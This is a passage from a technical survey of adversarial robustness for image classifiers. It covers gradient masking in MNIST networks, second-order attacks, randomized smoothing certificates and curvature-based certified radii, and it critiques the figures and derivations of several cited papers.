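Some of the high figures in the table are doubtful. The network trained with Madry and colleagues' method on ℓ2 perturbations kept 96.6% accuracy at size 4.0. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network of the same design on ℓ2 perturbations of up to 2.0, and it kept only 71.8% accuracy at size 2.0 under a combination of attacks. The training differed, but a gap this large suggests that neither PGD nor the new attack was very strong against the ℓ2-trained network.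 The figures near zero do not have this problem, because they are upper bounds on the networks' true accuracy under attack.

### A flat loss or a threshold?

Li and colleagues attribute their results to a "degenerate global minimum", a term they take from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). It refers to a weakness that Raghunathan and colleagues also described, in which training makes the attack fail without making the network robust. This was a known risk with single-step attacks, and Li and colleagues argue that it also occurs with PGD. As evidence, they show that gradients during PGD were much smaller on a TRADES network than on an ordinary one. They also note that ensemble training, which was designed to avoid the problem, removed the difference between PGD and their own attack.

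Small gradients alone need not stop an attack, because the attack can rescale them. In the workshop paper's formula for PGD, the step is a multiple of the gradient, so PGD slows down where the loss is flat, while the new attack always takes a full step. If the experiments followed the formula, this could explain part of the difference between the two attacks' results. It can't explain all of it, because Tramèr and Boneh ran ℓ2 PGD with rescaled gradients, 100 steps and 40 starting points, and still missed most of the adversarial perturbations that exist.

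Tramèr and Boneh offer a different explanation, gradient masking, in which adversarial perturbations exist nearby but the gradient does not lead towards them. They object that small gradients don't explain why PGD seems to work so well in the ℓ∞ norm. They found a mechanism in the network's first layer that explains both results. Three of that layer's filters have one large weight each and act as thresholds, computing ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(α(x − 0.7)) for a pixel value x and a positive constant α.

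Most MNIST pixels are either black (0) or white (1). An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel above 0.3 or lower a white one below 0.7, so these filters don't switch on or off. The loss stays smooth, and PGD can follow it. An ℓ2 attack of size 2.0 can raise 32 black pixels to 0.35, which switches their filters on and overrides the rest of the layer. But the filters' gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it gives PGD no information about which pixels to change. The loss rises in sharp steps along the direction a gradient-free attack finds.

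The table shows Tramèr and Boneh's results at an ℓ2 size of 2.0.

| Training | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack | Worst case per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| ℓ2 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

Only the ℓ2-trained network resists the gradient-free Boundary Attack, although PGD alone would make the ℓ∞-trained network seem more robust, even in the ℓ2 norm. Against the ℓ2-trained network, gradient-based attacks are stronger than the Boundary Attack, as one would expect without gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found gradient masking in MNIST networks trained on several norms at once. Like the ℓ∞-trained network, they resisted gradient-based attacks better than gradient-free ones.

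The threshold explanation fits the smoothed loss well. Noise lifts some black pixels above 0.3, so the averaged gradient includes the effect of filters that are off in the original image. The second one-dimensional example above models one such filter, and its curvature at the starting point is zero. Nobody in this exchange tested whether the attack succeeds for this reason, but only Tramèr and Boneh's account has direct support, which comes from the filters.

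It also explains why MNIST is unusual. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that rounding every pixel to black or white gives an ordinary network about as much ℓ∞ robustness as Madry and colleagues' training does. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, so a fixed threshold helps much less. On CIFAR-10, the first version of Li and colleagues' paper reports that the new attack lowered accuracy only from 69% to 63% at an ℓ2 size of 0.39, and the workshop paper reports no effect like the one on MNIST. Li and colleagues suggest that even a degenerate minimum is hard to reach on CIFAR-10 because its images have many dimensions. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results are consistent with little masking. They attacked an ℓ∞-trained network in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and its accuracy was under 20% against gradient-based attacks but 52.7% against a gradient-free one.

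### Second-order methods since then

*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) used the Taylor expansion for defence. It bounds the largest value of the loss's second-order approximation within the allowed perturbations and adds that bound to the training loss. The bound does not certify robustness, because the true loss can exceed the approximation.

Confident predictions also left Ma and colleagues' penalty with almost no effect. When they computed the derivatives at the original images, the network learned to predict with nearly 100% confidence, so the gradient and the Hessian almost vanished. They reduced the problem by computing the derivatives after one PGD step, where the network is less confident.

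On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the method seemed to beat adversarial training of the same network by 13 points under PGD. AutoAttack reversed the order. The last three rows show attacks from that set:

| Attack | SOAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.06% | 42.86% |
| Automatic PGD, usual loss | 53.40% | 41.57% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 35.94% | 47.84% |
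| Automatic PGD, loss based on logit differences | 18.25% | 38.99% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that the network may have adapted to attacks that use the ordinary loss, that it may partly mask its gradients, and that the approximation may be too inaccurate at this perturbation size. They argue that masking can't be the only cause of the apparent robustness, since gradient-free attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero. The 18.25% is still less than half of what adversarial training achieved.

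*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes an attack in the direction H⁻¹∇L. Qian and colleagues approximate this direction by combining the gradient with a few products such as H∇L and H²∇L. They compute each product from differences between gradients, so the attack retains curvature information, unlike Li and colleagues' average.

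However, the derivation is flawed. Li et al. try to find the perturbation that maximises the quadratic approximation of the loss by setting its derivative to zero. This gives −H⁻¹∇L, but their formula has the opposite sign. For the loss 1 + t + t² at t = 0, the derivative is zero at t = −0.5, which is the minimum. Their formula gives t = +0.5, which raises the loss but is not a maximum.

Qian and colleagues compared their attack with AutoAttack and with Li and colleagues' attack on two network designs. On most of the CIFAR-10 networks, Qian and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 points more than AutoAttack did. It was much weaker on the networks trained with SOAR, which kept 35.45% and 39.35% accuracy against it but only about 20% against AutoAttack. Li and colleagues' attack was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on the two networks trained with PGD and weaker on all the other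 defended networks.

These small differences are hard to trust. The row for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 lists accuracies of 80.64% on clean images, 50.96% under FGSM and 42.86% under PGD. Ma and colleagues had already published the same three figures for a smaller network, a ResNet-10. Qian and colleagues' MNIST table also repeats four of SOAR's CIFAR-10 figures. If the PGD-trained row describes Ma and colleagues' network, AutoAttack should leave at most 38.99% accuracy, which is what its strongest component leaves on its own, not the 40.59% in the table. The new attack, which leaves 38.19%, would then improve on AutoAttack by less than one point.

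## How does random noise yield a certified radius?

Li and colleagues proposed a certificate alongside their attack, based on randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. Each copy has fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A small shift of the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote shares can't change much either, whatever network classifies the copies. The certificate therefore needs no bound on the network's slopes. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, which returns the class with the most votes. The network that classifies each copy, called the base classifier, may still be vulnerable to small perturbations.

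### From noisy images to vote shares

Li and colleagues measure the change with the Rényi divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions Q and P and an order α > 1, it is

D(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[(Q/P)^α],

where E is the average over outcomes drawn from P. The divergence is zero when Q and P are identical, and it grows as Q puts more weight on outcomes that are rare under P.

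Let x be the original image and x′ a perturbed one. The divergence between their noisy copies is

α‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²).

This divergence depends only on α and on the length of the perturbation relative to the noise, so the number of pixels doesn't matter. Running the noisy copies through a classifier cannot increase the divergence, because a label holds no more information than the copy about which image the copy came from. The same expression therefore limits how far the vote shares at x′ can be from those at x.

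Lemma 1 of the paper gives the least divergence that can change the winner. Let p₁ and p₂ be the largest and second-largest vote shares at x. The change of winner that takes the least divergence brings the top two classes to a tie and keeps the other classes in proportion. Its divergence is

−log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M), with M = [½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α)).

M is a kind of average of p₁ and p₂ that leans towards the smaller one. A perturbation whose divergence is below this threshold cannot change the winner. Theorem 2 solves for the length of the perturbation and takes the best α:

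L = σ · sup √( −(2/α) · log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M) ), over all α > 1.

Suppose the winner gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%. At α = 1.5, M is 0.225 and the logarithm is log 0.45 ≈ −0.80, so L ≈ 1.03σ. No other α gives a noticeably larger L. With σ = 0.5, no perturbation shorter than about 0.51 can change the winner.

A version for the ℓ1 norm uses Laplace noise, whose density falls off as e^(−|z|/λ) for a scale λ. As α grows without limit, the divergence between the noisy copies approaches the ℓ1 size of the perturbation divided by λ, and the threshold approaches −log(1 − p₁ + p₂). The certified radius is therefore

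−λ · log(1 − p₁ + p₂),

or 1.61λ in the example. With two classes this is the best possible bound, which is easy to check in one dimension. Laplace noise stays below 1.61λ exactly 90% of the time, so a classifier with its threshold there gets 90% of the votes for one class, and a shift of 1.61λ produces a tie.

### The privacy argument that came first

Li and colleagues improved on PixelDP, the method that produced the first certificates for an ImageNet network (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*). PixelDP adapts differential privacy, a standard for publishing results computed from a database without revealing any single record. A randomised computation meets the standard if changing one record changes the probability of any set of results only slightly, from P to at most e^ε·P + δ. PixelDP treats the image as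 the database and its pixels as the records, and measures the size of a change with a norm instead of counting the changed records.

If the noise gives this protection against every perturbation up to some length, the winner's share can fall and a rival's can rise only by that much. The winner therefore stays ahead whenever

p₁ > e^(2ε)·p₂ + (1 + e^ε)·δ.

The condition guarantees the result, so δ is not a probability of failure. Gaussian noise gives the protection against perturbations of length up to σε/√(2 log(1.25/δ)), for ε up to 1. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the largest radius is 0.39σ, at ε ≈ 0.95 and δ ≈ 0.065.

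PixelDP can also add the noise after the first layer if that layer has a known Lipschitz constant. It can instead add the noise inside a small separate network placed in front of the classifier, which leaves the classifier's structure unchanged.

### The worst classifier with the same votes

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares. They looked for the classifier that gives class A the fewest votes at x′ among all those that give it 90% of the votes at x.

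The worst classifier follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests that *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states for general noise distributions. This classifier must assign A to a set of noisy images that has 90% of the probability around x. A's share at x′ is smallest when the set contains the images that are least likely around x′ relative to their likelihood around x. We can build this set by ranking all noisy images by their density around x′ divided by their density around x, then adding them from the lowest ratio upwards until the set reaches 90%. Swapping any part of it for images outside it with the same total probability around x would leave A's share at x unchanged and could not lower its share at x′.

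For Gaussian noise and a perturbation r = x′ − x, the ratio at a noisy image w is

exp( r·(w − x)/σ² − ‖r‖²/(2σ²) ).

This depends only on how far w lies along the direction of r. The worst classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian, so the boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28σ from x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At x′ the share of A has dropped to

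Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖r‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as the perturbation is shorter than 1.28σ. By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + ‖r‖/σ). The two limits meet at

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ),

which is Cohen and colleagues' certified radius.

The bound is tight when only the vote shares are known. The worst classifier has exactly those shares, and its winner changes just beyond R, so any formula that certified a larger radius from the shares alone would be wrong for that classifier. For linear classifiers, R is the exact margin. The classifier in the first section with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1) had a margin of 1. With σ = 0.5, the boundary is two standard deviations away, so 97.7% of the votes agree and R = 0.5 × 2 = 1. With σ = 1, only 84.1% agree, but R is still 1.

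A network's boundary usually isn't flat, so the smoothed classifier's true margin can be larger than R. Certificates that use the gradient of the vote share as well as its value, as in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, can give a radius closer to the true margin.

The table compares the three formulas for two classes, with radii in multiples of σ.

| Vote shares | PixelDP | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
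|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |

The middle column can be recomputed from Li and colleagues' own formula. The version in Cohen and colleagues' appendix would give an unlimited radius in all three rows, because it prints the outer exponent as 1 − α instead of 1/(1 − α).

Li and colleagues agree that the newer bound is tighter for ℓ2, but argue that it is hard to extend to other norms because it relies on noise that is the same in every direction. The Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't require such noise, but the worst set of images is harder to work out when the density ratio depends on more than position along one line.

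Smoothing is also related to the Lipschitz certificates of the earlier sections. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a vote share, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The difference between two such functions can therefore change by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, so dividing the gap Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) by 2/σ gives R. Smoothing provides a small known constant for any network, without the layer restrictions of a 1-Lipschitz network, but the network must then classify noisy images well.

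### Training for noisy images

Networks trained only on clean images classify noisy copies poorly, because the copies look very different from the training images. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 27.7, about 43 times the radius that a 90% vote certifies. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that a smoothed network with ordinary training won a certifiable majority for the correct class on only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Training on noisy images raised this to 63.4%. On ImageNet, it raised the share from 0.4% to 56.5%.

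Cohen and colleagues, like Lecuyer and colleagues before them, train the network to predict the correct label for noisy copies of each image. Li and colleagues use stability training instead. It keeps the usual loss on the clean image and adds a multiple of

−Σ P(j | x) · log P(j | x + noise),

where P(j | x) is the network's probability for class j and the sum is over all classes. This term is small only when the network makes the same prediction for both copies and is confident about it, which is what produces a lopsided vote. It resembles the extra term in TRADES, with random noise in place of an attack, so training takes little additional time. Li and colleagues report that stability training generally certified more images than training on noisy copies alone.

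For given vote shares, the radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also hides more of the image and makes the vote closer, which reduces the radius. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ2 radii. Accuracy on clean images is for the smoothed classifier.

| σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
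| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Li and colleagues note that the ideal amount of noise grows with the size of the attack, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Choosing σ separately for each image doesn't easily solve this, because the proof compares the votes at x and x′ under the same σ.

Classifiers can tolerate more noise in larger images. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so a classifier that first shrinks the image this way can use twice the σ and certify twice the radius for the same votes. This is partly an effect of the ℓ2 norm, since the same change per pixel produces a perturbation with twice the norm in an image with four times as many pixels.

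### How many votes does a certificate need?

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so the certificate uses a lower limit on p₁ and an upper limit on p₂. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 votes to pick the likely winner, then 100,000 fresh votes to estimate its share. Reusing the first votes would bias the estimate towards whichever class happened to be overrepresented in them. From the fresh votes they compute a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the winner's share, using the exact binomial distribution. At 99.9% confidence, this limit exceeds the true share with probability at most 0.001. They assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up. If the lower limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

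The certificate therefore has a small chance of error, which comes from the random votes and not from the attacker. For the same share of agreeing votes, a larger number of votes certifies a larger radius. If 90 out of 100 votes agree, the lower limit at 95% confidence is 83.6%, and Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 0.98σ. If 90,000 out of 100,000 agree, the formula gives 1.26σ even at 99.9% confidence, close to the ideal 1.28σ.

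Even when the votes are unanimous, the certified radius is limited. With 100,000 votes at 99.9% confidence, the procedure can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, which explains the zeros in the table. Ten times as many votes would raise this limit only to 4.35σ. The summary of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results is therefore wrong to attribute 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 to σ = 0.5, since no image can have a certified radius above 1.91 at that noise level. Their full results show that the 19% was achieved with σ = 1, where clean accuracy is 44%, not 57%.

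Classifying an image also requires multiple votes, even without a radius. If 90% of noisy runs return the majority class, a single run returns a different class one time in ten, though Li and colleagues' algorithm suggests that one run is enough. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12% of images, while certification took 110 seconds.

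### What Li and colleagues certified

Li, Chen and colleagues used far fewer votes in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2019). They found 100 per image sufficient, took the limits of 95% confidence intervals for p₁ and p₂, and multiplied the resulting accuracy by 0.95 to allow for errors. They compared their results with a 2018 method by Eric Wong and three co-authors, which trains networks using bounds from relaxation. A cascade version of that method trains several robust classifiers in sequence. The certified figures are for an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

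| Method | MNIST certified | MNIST clean | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-10 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, single network | 43.5% | 88.2% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| Wong, cascade | 74.6% | 81.4% | 58.7% | 68.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 69.0% | 98.9% | 65.6% | 80.5% |

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' method certified more images and misclassified fewer clean ones than Wong's cascade. On MNIST, the cascade certified more images but misclassified many more clean ones. The cascade's guarantees also hold with certainty. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the largest LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at the same radius without randomness.

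Li and colleagues also report certifying 51% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.4 with σ = 0.7. The table's 69.0% at a radius of 1.58 is consistent with this only if the settings differ, because certified accuracy can't increase with radius for a fixed classifier and procedure. The table probably uses a larger σ.

The 51% is also incompatible with 100 votes per image at 95% confidence. With an allowance for estimating two shares at once, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 1.46σ by Li and colleagues' formula, or 1.02 for σ = 0.7. Cohen and colleagues' formula would give 1.26. Reaching 1.4 with Li and colleagues' formula takes about 500 unanimous votes, so they must have used more than 100 votes or a lower confidence level for this figure.

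### Better votes

Since no formula can give a larger radius from the vote shares alone, much of the later work tries to raise the winner's share. SmoothAdv (2019) uses adversarial training but attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. Each attack looks for a perturbation that lowers the correct class's average score over several noisy copies, and the network then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1, with the best σ for each radius. MACER (2020) saves computation by not running attacks during training. Lin and colleagues describe its training objective as maximising the certified radius directly.

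Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Each noisy copy passes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the resulting label counts as one vote. The proof holds for any base classifier, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together. It still holds if the denoiser sometimes alters the image badly, though the correct label may lose votes. Diffusion models suit this role because they learn to generate images by removing Gaussian noise.

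*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists ImageNet results for two methods of this kind. Denoising with a pretrained diffusion model certified 54.3% of images at radius 1 and 29.5% at radius 2. DensePure, another diffusion method, certified 67.0% and 42.2% at the same radii. Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% and 19%. The LipNeXt trained for radius 1 certified only 22.4% at that radius, but its guarantee is certain and requires a single run of the network.

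The denoisers make certification much slower. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 25.6 minutes per image for the pretrained diffusion model and 36.5 minutes for DensePure, compared with 3.0 minutes for ordinary randomized smoothing.

### Cheaper certification

Drawing fewer votes can save time without losing the guarantee. Lin and colleagues compare several methods that do this on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. A 2024 method by Václav Voráček uses confidence sequences, which are limits that remain valid whenever sampling stops, so it can stop early on easy images. It cut the time per image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell only from 41.4% to 40.9%. Accelerated Smoothing trains a second network to predict the vote counts. It took 0.4 seconds, with a reported certified accuracy of 48.1%, but Lin and colleagues note that it has no formal guarantee because nothing proves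 that the predicted counts match the real ones.

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, Lin and colleagues' method, replaces the votes with a calculation. It uses the Jacobian to make a linear approximation of the network's features near the image, which makes the logits under noise approximately Gaussian. It adds some uncertainty about the last layer's weights and approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. It then draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, counts how often each class has the highest probability, and puts a lower limit on the most frequent winner's share of the samples into Cohen and colleagues' formula. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and on a Raspberry Pi it was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

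Lin and colleagues' theory doesn't support their claim that the method preserves formal guarantees. Their Theorem 4.2 bounds the difference between the Gaussian model of the logits and the Dirichlet distribution, but only up to an unspecified constant and higher-order terms, and it doesn't bound the error of the straight-line extrapolation. The confidence interval covers the randomness of sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The method therefore doesn't provide the lower limit on the real vote share that Cohen and colleagues' formula requires.

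The extrapolation error is probably very large. In Szymkowiak and colleagues' measurements, the Jacobian's predictions typically failed within a third of a grey level, while noise with σ = 0.5 moves each pixel value by about 127 grey levels.

Lin and colleagues' results show that the certificates are wrong for networks with ordinary training. With σ = 0.5, a certified radius of 1 requires the winning class to have at least 97.7% of the votes. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports that 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images are classified correctly with such a radius. But when Lin and colleagues counted 100,000 real votes per image on a network trained in the same way, they could certify 0.0% of images at radius 1. If the winning class really had at least 97.7% of the votes on three quarters of the images, the count would have certified many of them.

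Training on noisy images makes the contradiction clearer. It greatly increases the number of images that real votes can certify, so a method that tracked those votes would have shown a large gain. Lin and colleagues found that it slightly lowered the certified accuracy they measured with their own method. They attribute the drop to logits that no longer suit the approximation.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues' method uses no noise at prediction time. It fine-tunes an encoder so that the features of each class form roughly a Gaussian cloud, and assigns an image to the cloud that fits its features best. The score gap between two classes is then a quadratic function of the features. If the gap is m, half its steepest slope at the image's features is c, and its most negative curvature contributes at most −λ per squared unit of distance, the gap stays positive out to a distance of

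m / ( √(c² + λm) + c ).

This part of the argument is sound, but the distance it gives is measured in the features, not the image. Converting it into an image radius requires an upper bound on the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. Emmanouilidis and colleagues only estimate this constant using CLEVER, which extrapolates from the slopes at sampled points and may underestimate it. Their certified accuracies of 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 45.7% on ImageNet at radius 1 are therefore estimates, not proven lower bounds.

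Their theorem also allows for features that don't follow the Gaussian clouds exactly, by subtracting √(ε/2) from the certified accuracy, where ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution of features and the fitted one. A divergence of only 0.02 lowers the certified accuracy by ten percentage points. This adjusts the share of images that receive a certificate, but doesn't correct an individual radius computed from too low a Lipschitz estimate.

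## How do bounds on curvature yield a certificate?

A Lipschitz certificate assumes that the score gap shrinks at the steepest possible rate from the start. The gradient at the image, which takes one backward pass to compute, often shows that the gap initially shrinks more slowly. A curvature certificate combines this gradient with a proven limit on how fast the gradient can change.

### A slope and a limit on its growth

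Let m be the gap between the winning class and one rival at the image, g the length of the gap's gradient there, and K an upper limit on the gap's curvature. At distance t from the image, the gap shrinks by at most g + Kt per unit of distance, whatever the direction. Adding up these losses shows that the gap at distance t is at least

m − gt − ½Kt².

This expression reaches zero at

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K,

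which is the certified radius in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. The full certificate is the smallest such radius over all rivals. Checking the runner-up alone isn't enough, because a rival that starts further behind may have a steeper or more sharply curved gap.

The Lipschitz radius for the same gap is m/L, where L limits the slope of the gap everywhere. With m = 1, g = 1 and L = 2, it is 0.5. The curvature radius is 0.83 if K = 0.5, exactly 0.5 if K = 4, and 0.36 if K = 10, so curvature helps only when it is small. In these symbols, the paper's condition for the curvature radius to be at least as large is

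K ≤ 2L(L − g)/m.

If the gap already shrinks at the steepest rate at the image (g = L), a curvature bound cannot improve on the Lipschitz radius. The condition for improving on it also becomes stricter as the gap grows. With K = 4, a gap of 0.5 gives a curvature radius of 0.31 and a Lipschitz radius of 0.25, but a gap of 2 gives a curvature radius of 0.78 and a Lipschitz radius of 1. Curvature certificates are therefore most useful for images near the decision boundary.

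Combining the limits on slope and curvature can give a larger radius than either alone. With K = 4, the slope cannot reach its maximum of 2 before distance 0.25, and by then the gap has shrunk by at most 0.375. Closing the remaining 0.625 takes at least another 0.31, for a total radius of 0.56.

### Finding the nearest boundary point

Singla and Feizi use the curvature limit differently, in a method that can sometimes find the exact margin. Let f(x) be the score gap at a point x, and x₀ the original image. For some number η ≥ 0, they minimise

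½‖x − x₀‖² + η·f(x)

over all points x. At the nearest boundary point f is zero, so the expression there equals half the squared distance to the boundary. Its minimum over all points can't be larger than that. Every η therefore gives a lower bound on the distance, and they search for the η that gives the best one. This is known as the dual problem.

For a general network, the minimisation is as hard as the original problem, because the expression may have many local minima. The curvature limit removes this difficulty when η is at most 1/K. The squared distance contributes a curvature of 1 in every direction and η·f contributes at least −ηK, so the total is never negative. The expression is therefore convex, and gradient descent can find its minimum.

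If the minimising point lies on the decision boundary, it is the nearest boundary point for that rival, and the certificate is exact. This requires K times the distance to be no larger than the slope of the gap at the nearest boundary point. The condition is more likely to hold when the network has low curvature or the image is close to the boundary.

When the condition fails, the method still gives a valid radius. Suppose the gap is 1 − t in one dimension, so the boundary is at distance 1, but the best available curvature limit is 4. The largest allowed η is then 0.25. The minimising point is at t = 0.25, where the expression equals 0.219, which proves that the boundary is at least √(2 × 0.219) = 0.66 away. The closed formula gives 0.5, and the dual value never gives a smaller radius than that formula with the same K. However, Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance from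 the image to the minimising point, which is only 0.25 here. This radius is valid but smaller than the one the dual value proves.

The same approach can find the worst perturbation of a given size. Singla and Feizi train networks on these perturbations and add the curvature bound to the loss as a penalty.

### Bounding the Hessian layer by layer

All the curvature of such a network comes from its activation functions, since multiplying by weights and adding constants are linear operations. Singla and Feizi write the Hessian of a logit as a sum with one term for each hidden layer,

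BᵀDB,

where B is the Jacobian from the input to that layer and D is a diagonal matrix. Each entry of D is the second derivative of one unit's activation, multiplied by the slope of the logit with respect to that unit's output.

With one hidden layer, B is the first weight matrix, and only the activations' second derivatives depend on the input. Setting each entry of D to its largest or smallest value bounds the curvature at every input. In deeper networks, B and D both vary with the input. Singla and Feizi bound B by the product of the layers' spectral norms and the activation function's maximum slope, and bound the slopes in D by multiplying the absolute values of the later weights.

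Because B appears twice in each term, the curvature limit can grow roughly as the square of the Lipschitz limit. Consider a network with one unit per layer, where every weight is 2. Its activation is softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU with slope at most 1 and second derivative at most 1/4. With four layers, the Lipschitz limit is 16 and the curvature limit is 56. With eight layers, the limits are 256 and 16,256.

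The table gives mean certified ℓ2 radii from Singla and Feizi's experiments on MNIST networks with sigmoid activations, over 150 correctly classified images. CROWN is a relaxation method that encloses each activation function between two straight lines.

| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 2 | Curvature penalty | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.069 |
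| 3 | Curvature penalty | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.0045 |
| 4 | Curvature penalty | 0.41 | 1.05 |

Without the penalty, the curvature certificate is almost useless by the fourth layer. The penalty restores the certificate and lowers clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. Unlike a Jacobian penalty, this penalty lowers a bound that holds at every input, so the benefit extends to test images.

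The method doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 and no finite K limits its rate of change. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi instead find a quadratic function that never exceeds the score gap.

A curvature bound for a ball around the image can be lower than the global one. Singla and Feizi start with the ball they have already certified, recompute the bound inside it, and repeat with the new radius. The local bound holds only inside the ball, so they shorten any gradient-descent step that would leave it. This raised the mean radius from 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary two-layer networks, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 for those trained with the penalty. For deeper networks, the local bounds were not much better than the global ones.

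### Results on MNIST

The next table compares Singla and Feizi's training method with the best of the methods they classify as interval-bound propagation, which tracks a range of possible values for every unit. The certified figures are for an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

| Layers | Clean, curvature | Certified, curvature | Clean, interval bounds | Certified, interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
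| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, the advantage was much smaller, with 54.39% against 48.61% for two-layer networks and 49.6% against 48.08% for four-layer networks. Stronger baselines than those used were also available for MNIST. At the same radius, Li and colleagues had certified 69.0% of images using random noise, and Wong's cascade had certified 74.6%, though with much lower clean accuracy.

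Singla and Feizi state that they compute certificates only against the runner-up class unless they specify otherwise. If this applies to the certified accuracies in the table, the certificates guarantee only that the runner-up cannot overtake the winner within the radius. One of the other eight classes might, so the true certified accuracies could be lower.

With the curvature penalty, the method found provably nearest boundary points for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of MNIST test images on two-, three- and four-layer sigmoid networks, compared with 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01% without it. On all three penalised networks, it also found the provably worst perturbation of size 0.5 for every image. These results are exact, which is unusual for a method that doesn't search through combinations of unit states, but the networks are small and fully connected. Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main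 comparison because such networks classify it poorly.

### A rule for combining layers

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* extends the approach to convolutions, shortcut connections and networks with several outputs. It builds up the curvature limit with one rule. If a function u feeds into a function v, the combined function has a curvature limit of

L_v·K_u + K_v·L_u²,

where L and K are the Lipschitz and curvature limits of each part. The first term covers changes in the slope of u, which v can magnify by L_v. The second covers changes in the slope of v. Moving the input by one unit moves the input of v by up to L_u, which changes its slope by up to K_v·L_u, and the chain rule multiplies this by the slope of u, which adds another factor of L_u.

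If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the rule reduces to adding up the layers' curvature bounds, so the total no longer grows exponentially with depth. The rule also doesn't require second derivatives, so it covers the usual form of the ELU activation, which returns z for positive inputs and e^z − 1 for negative ones. Its slope changes gradually, but its second derivative jumps at zero.

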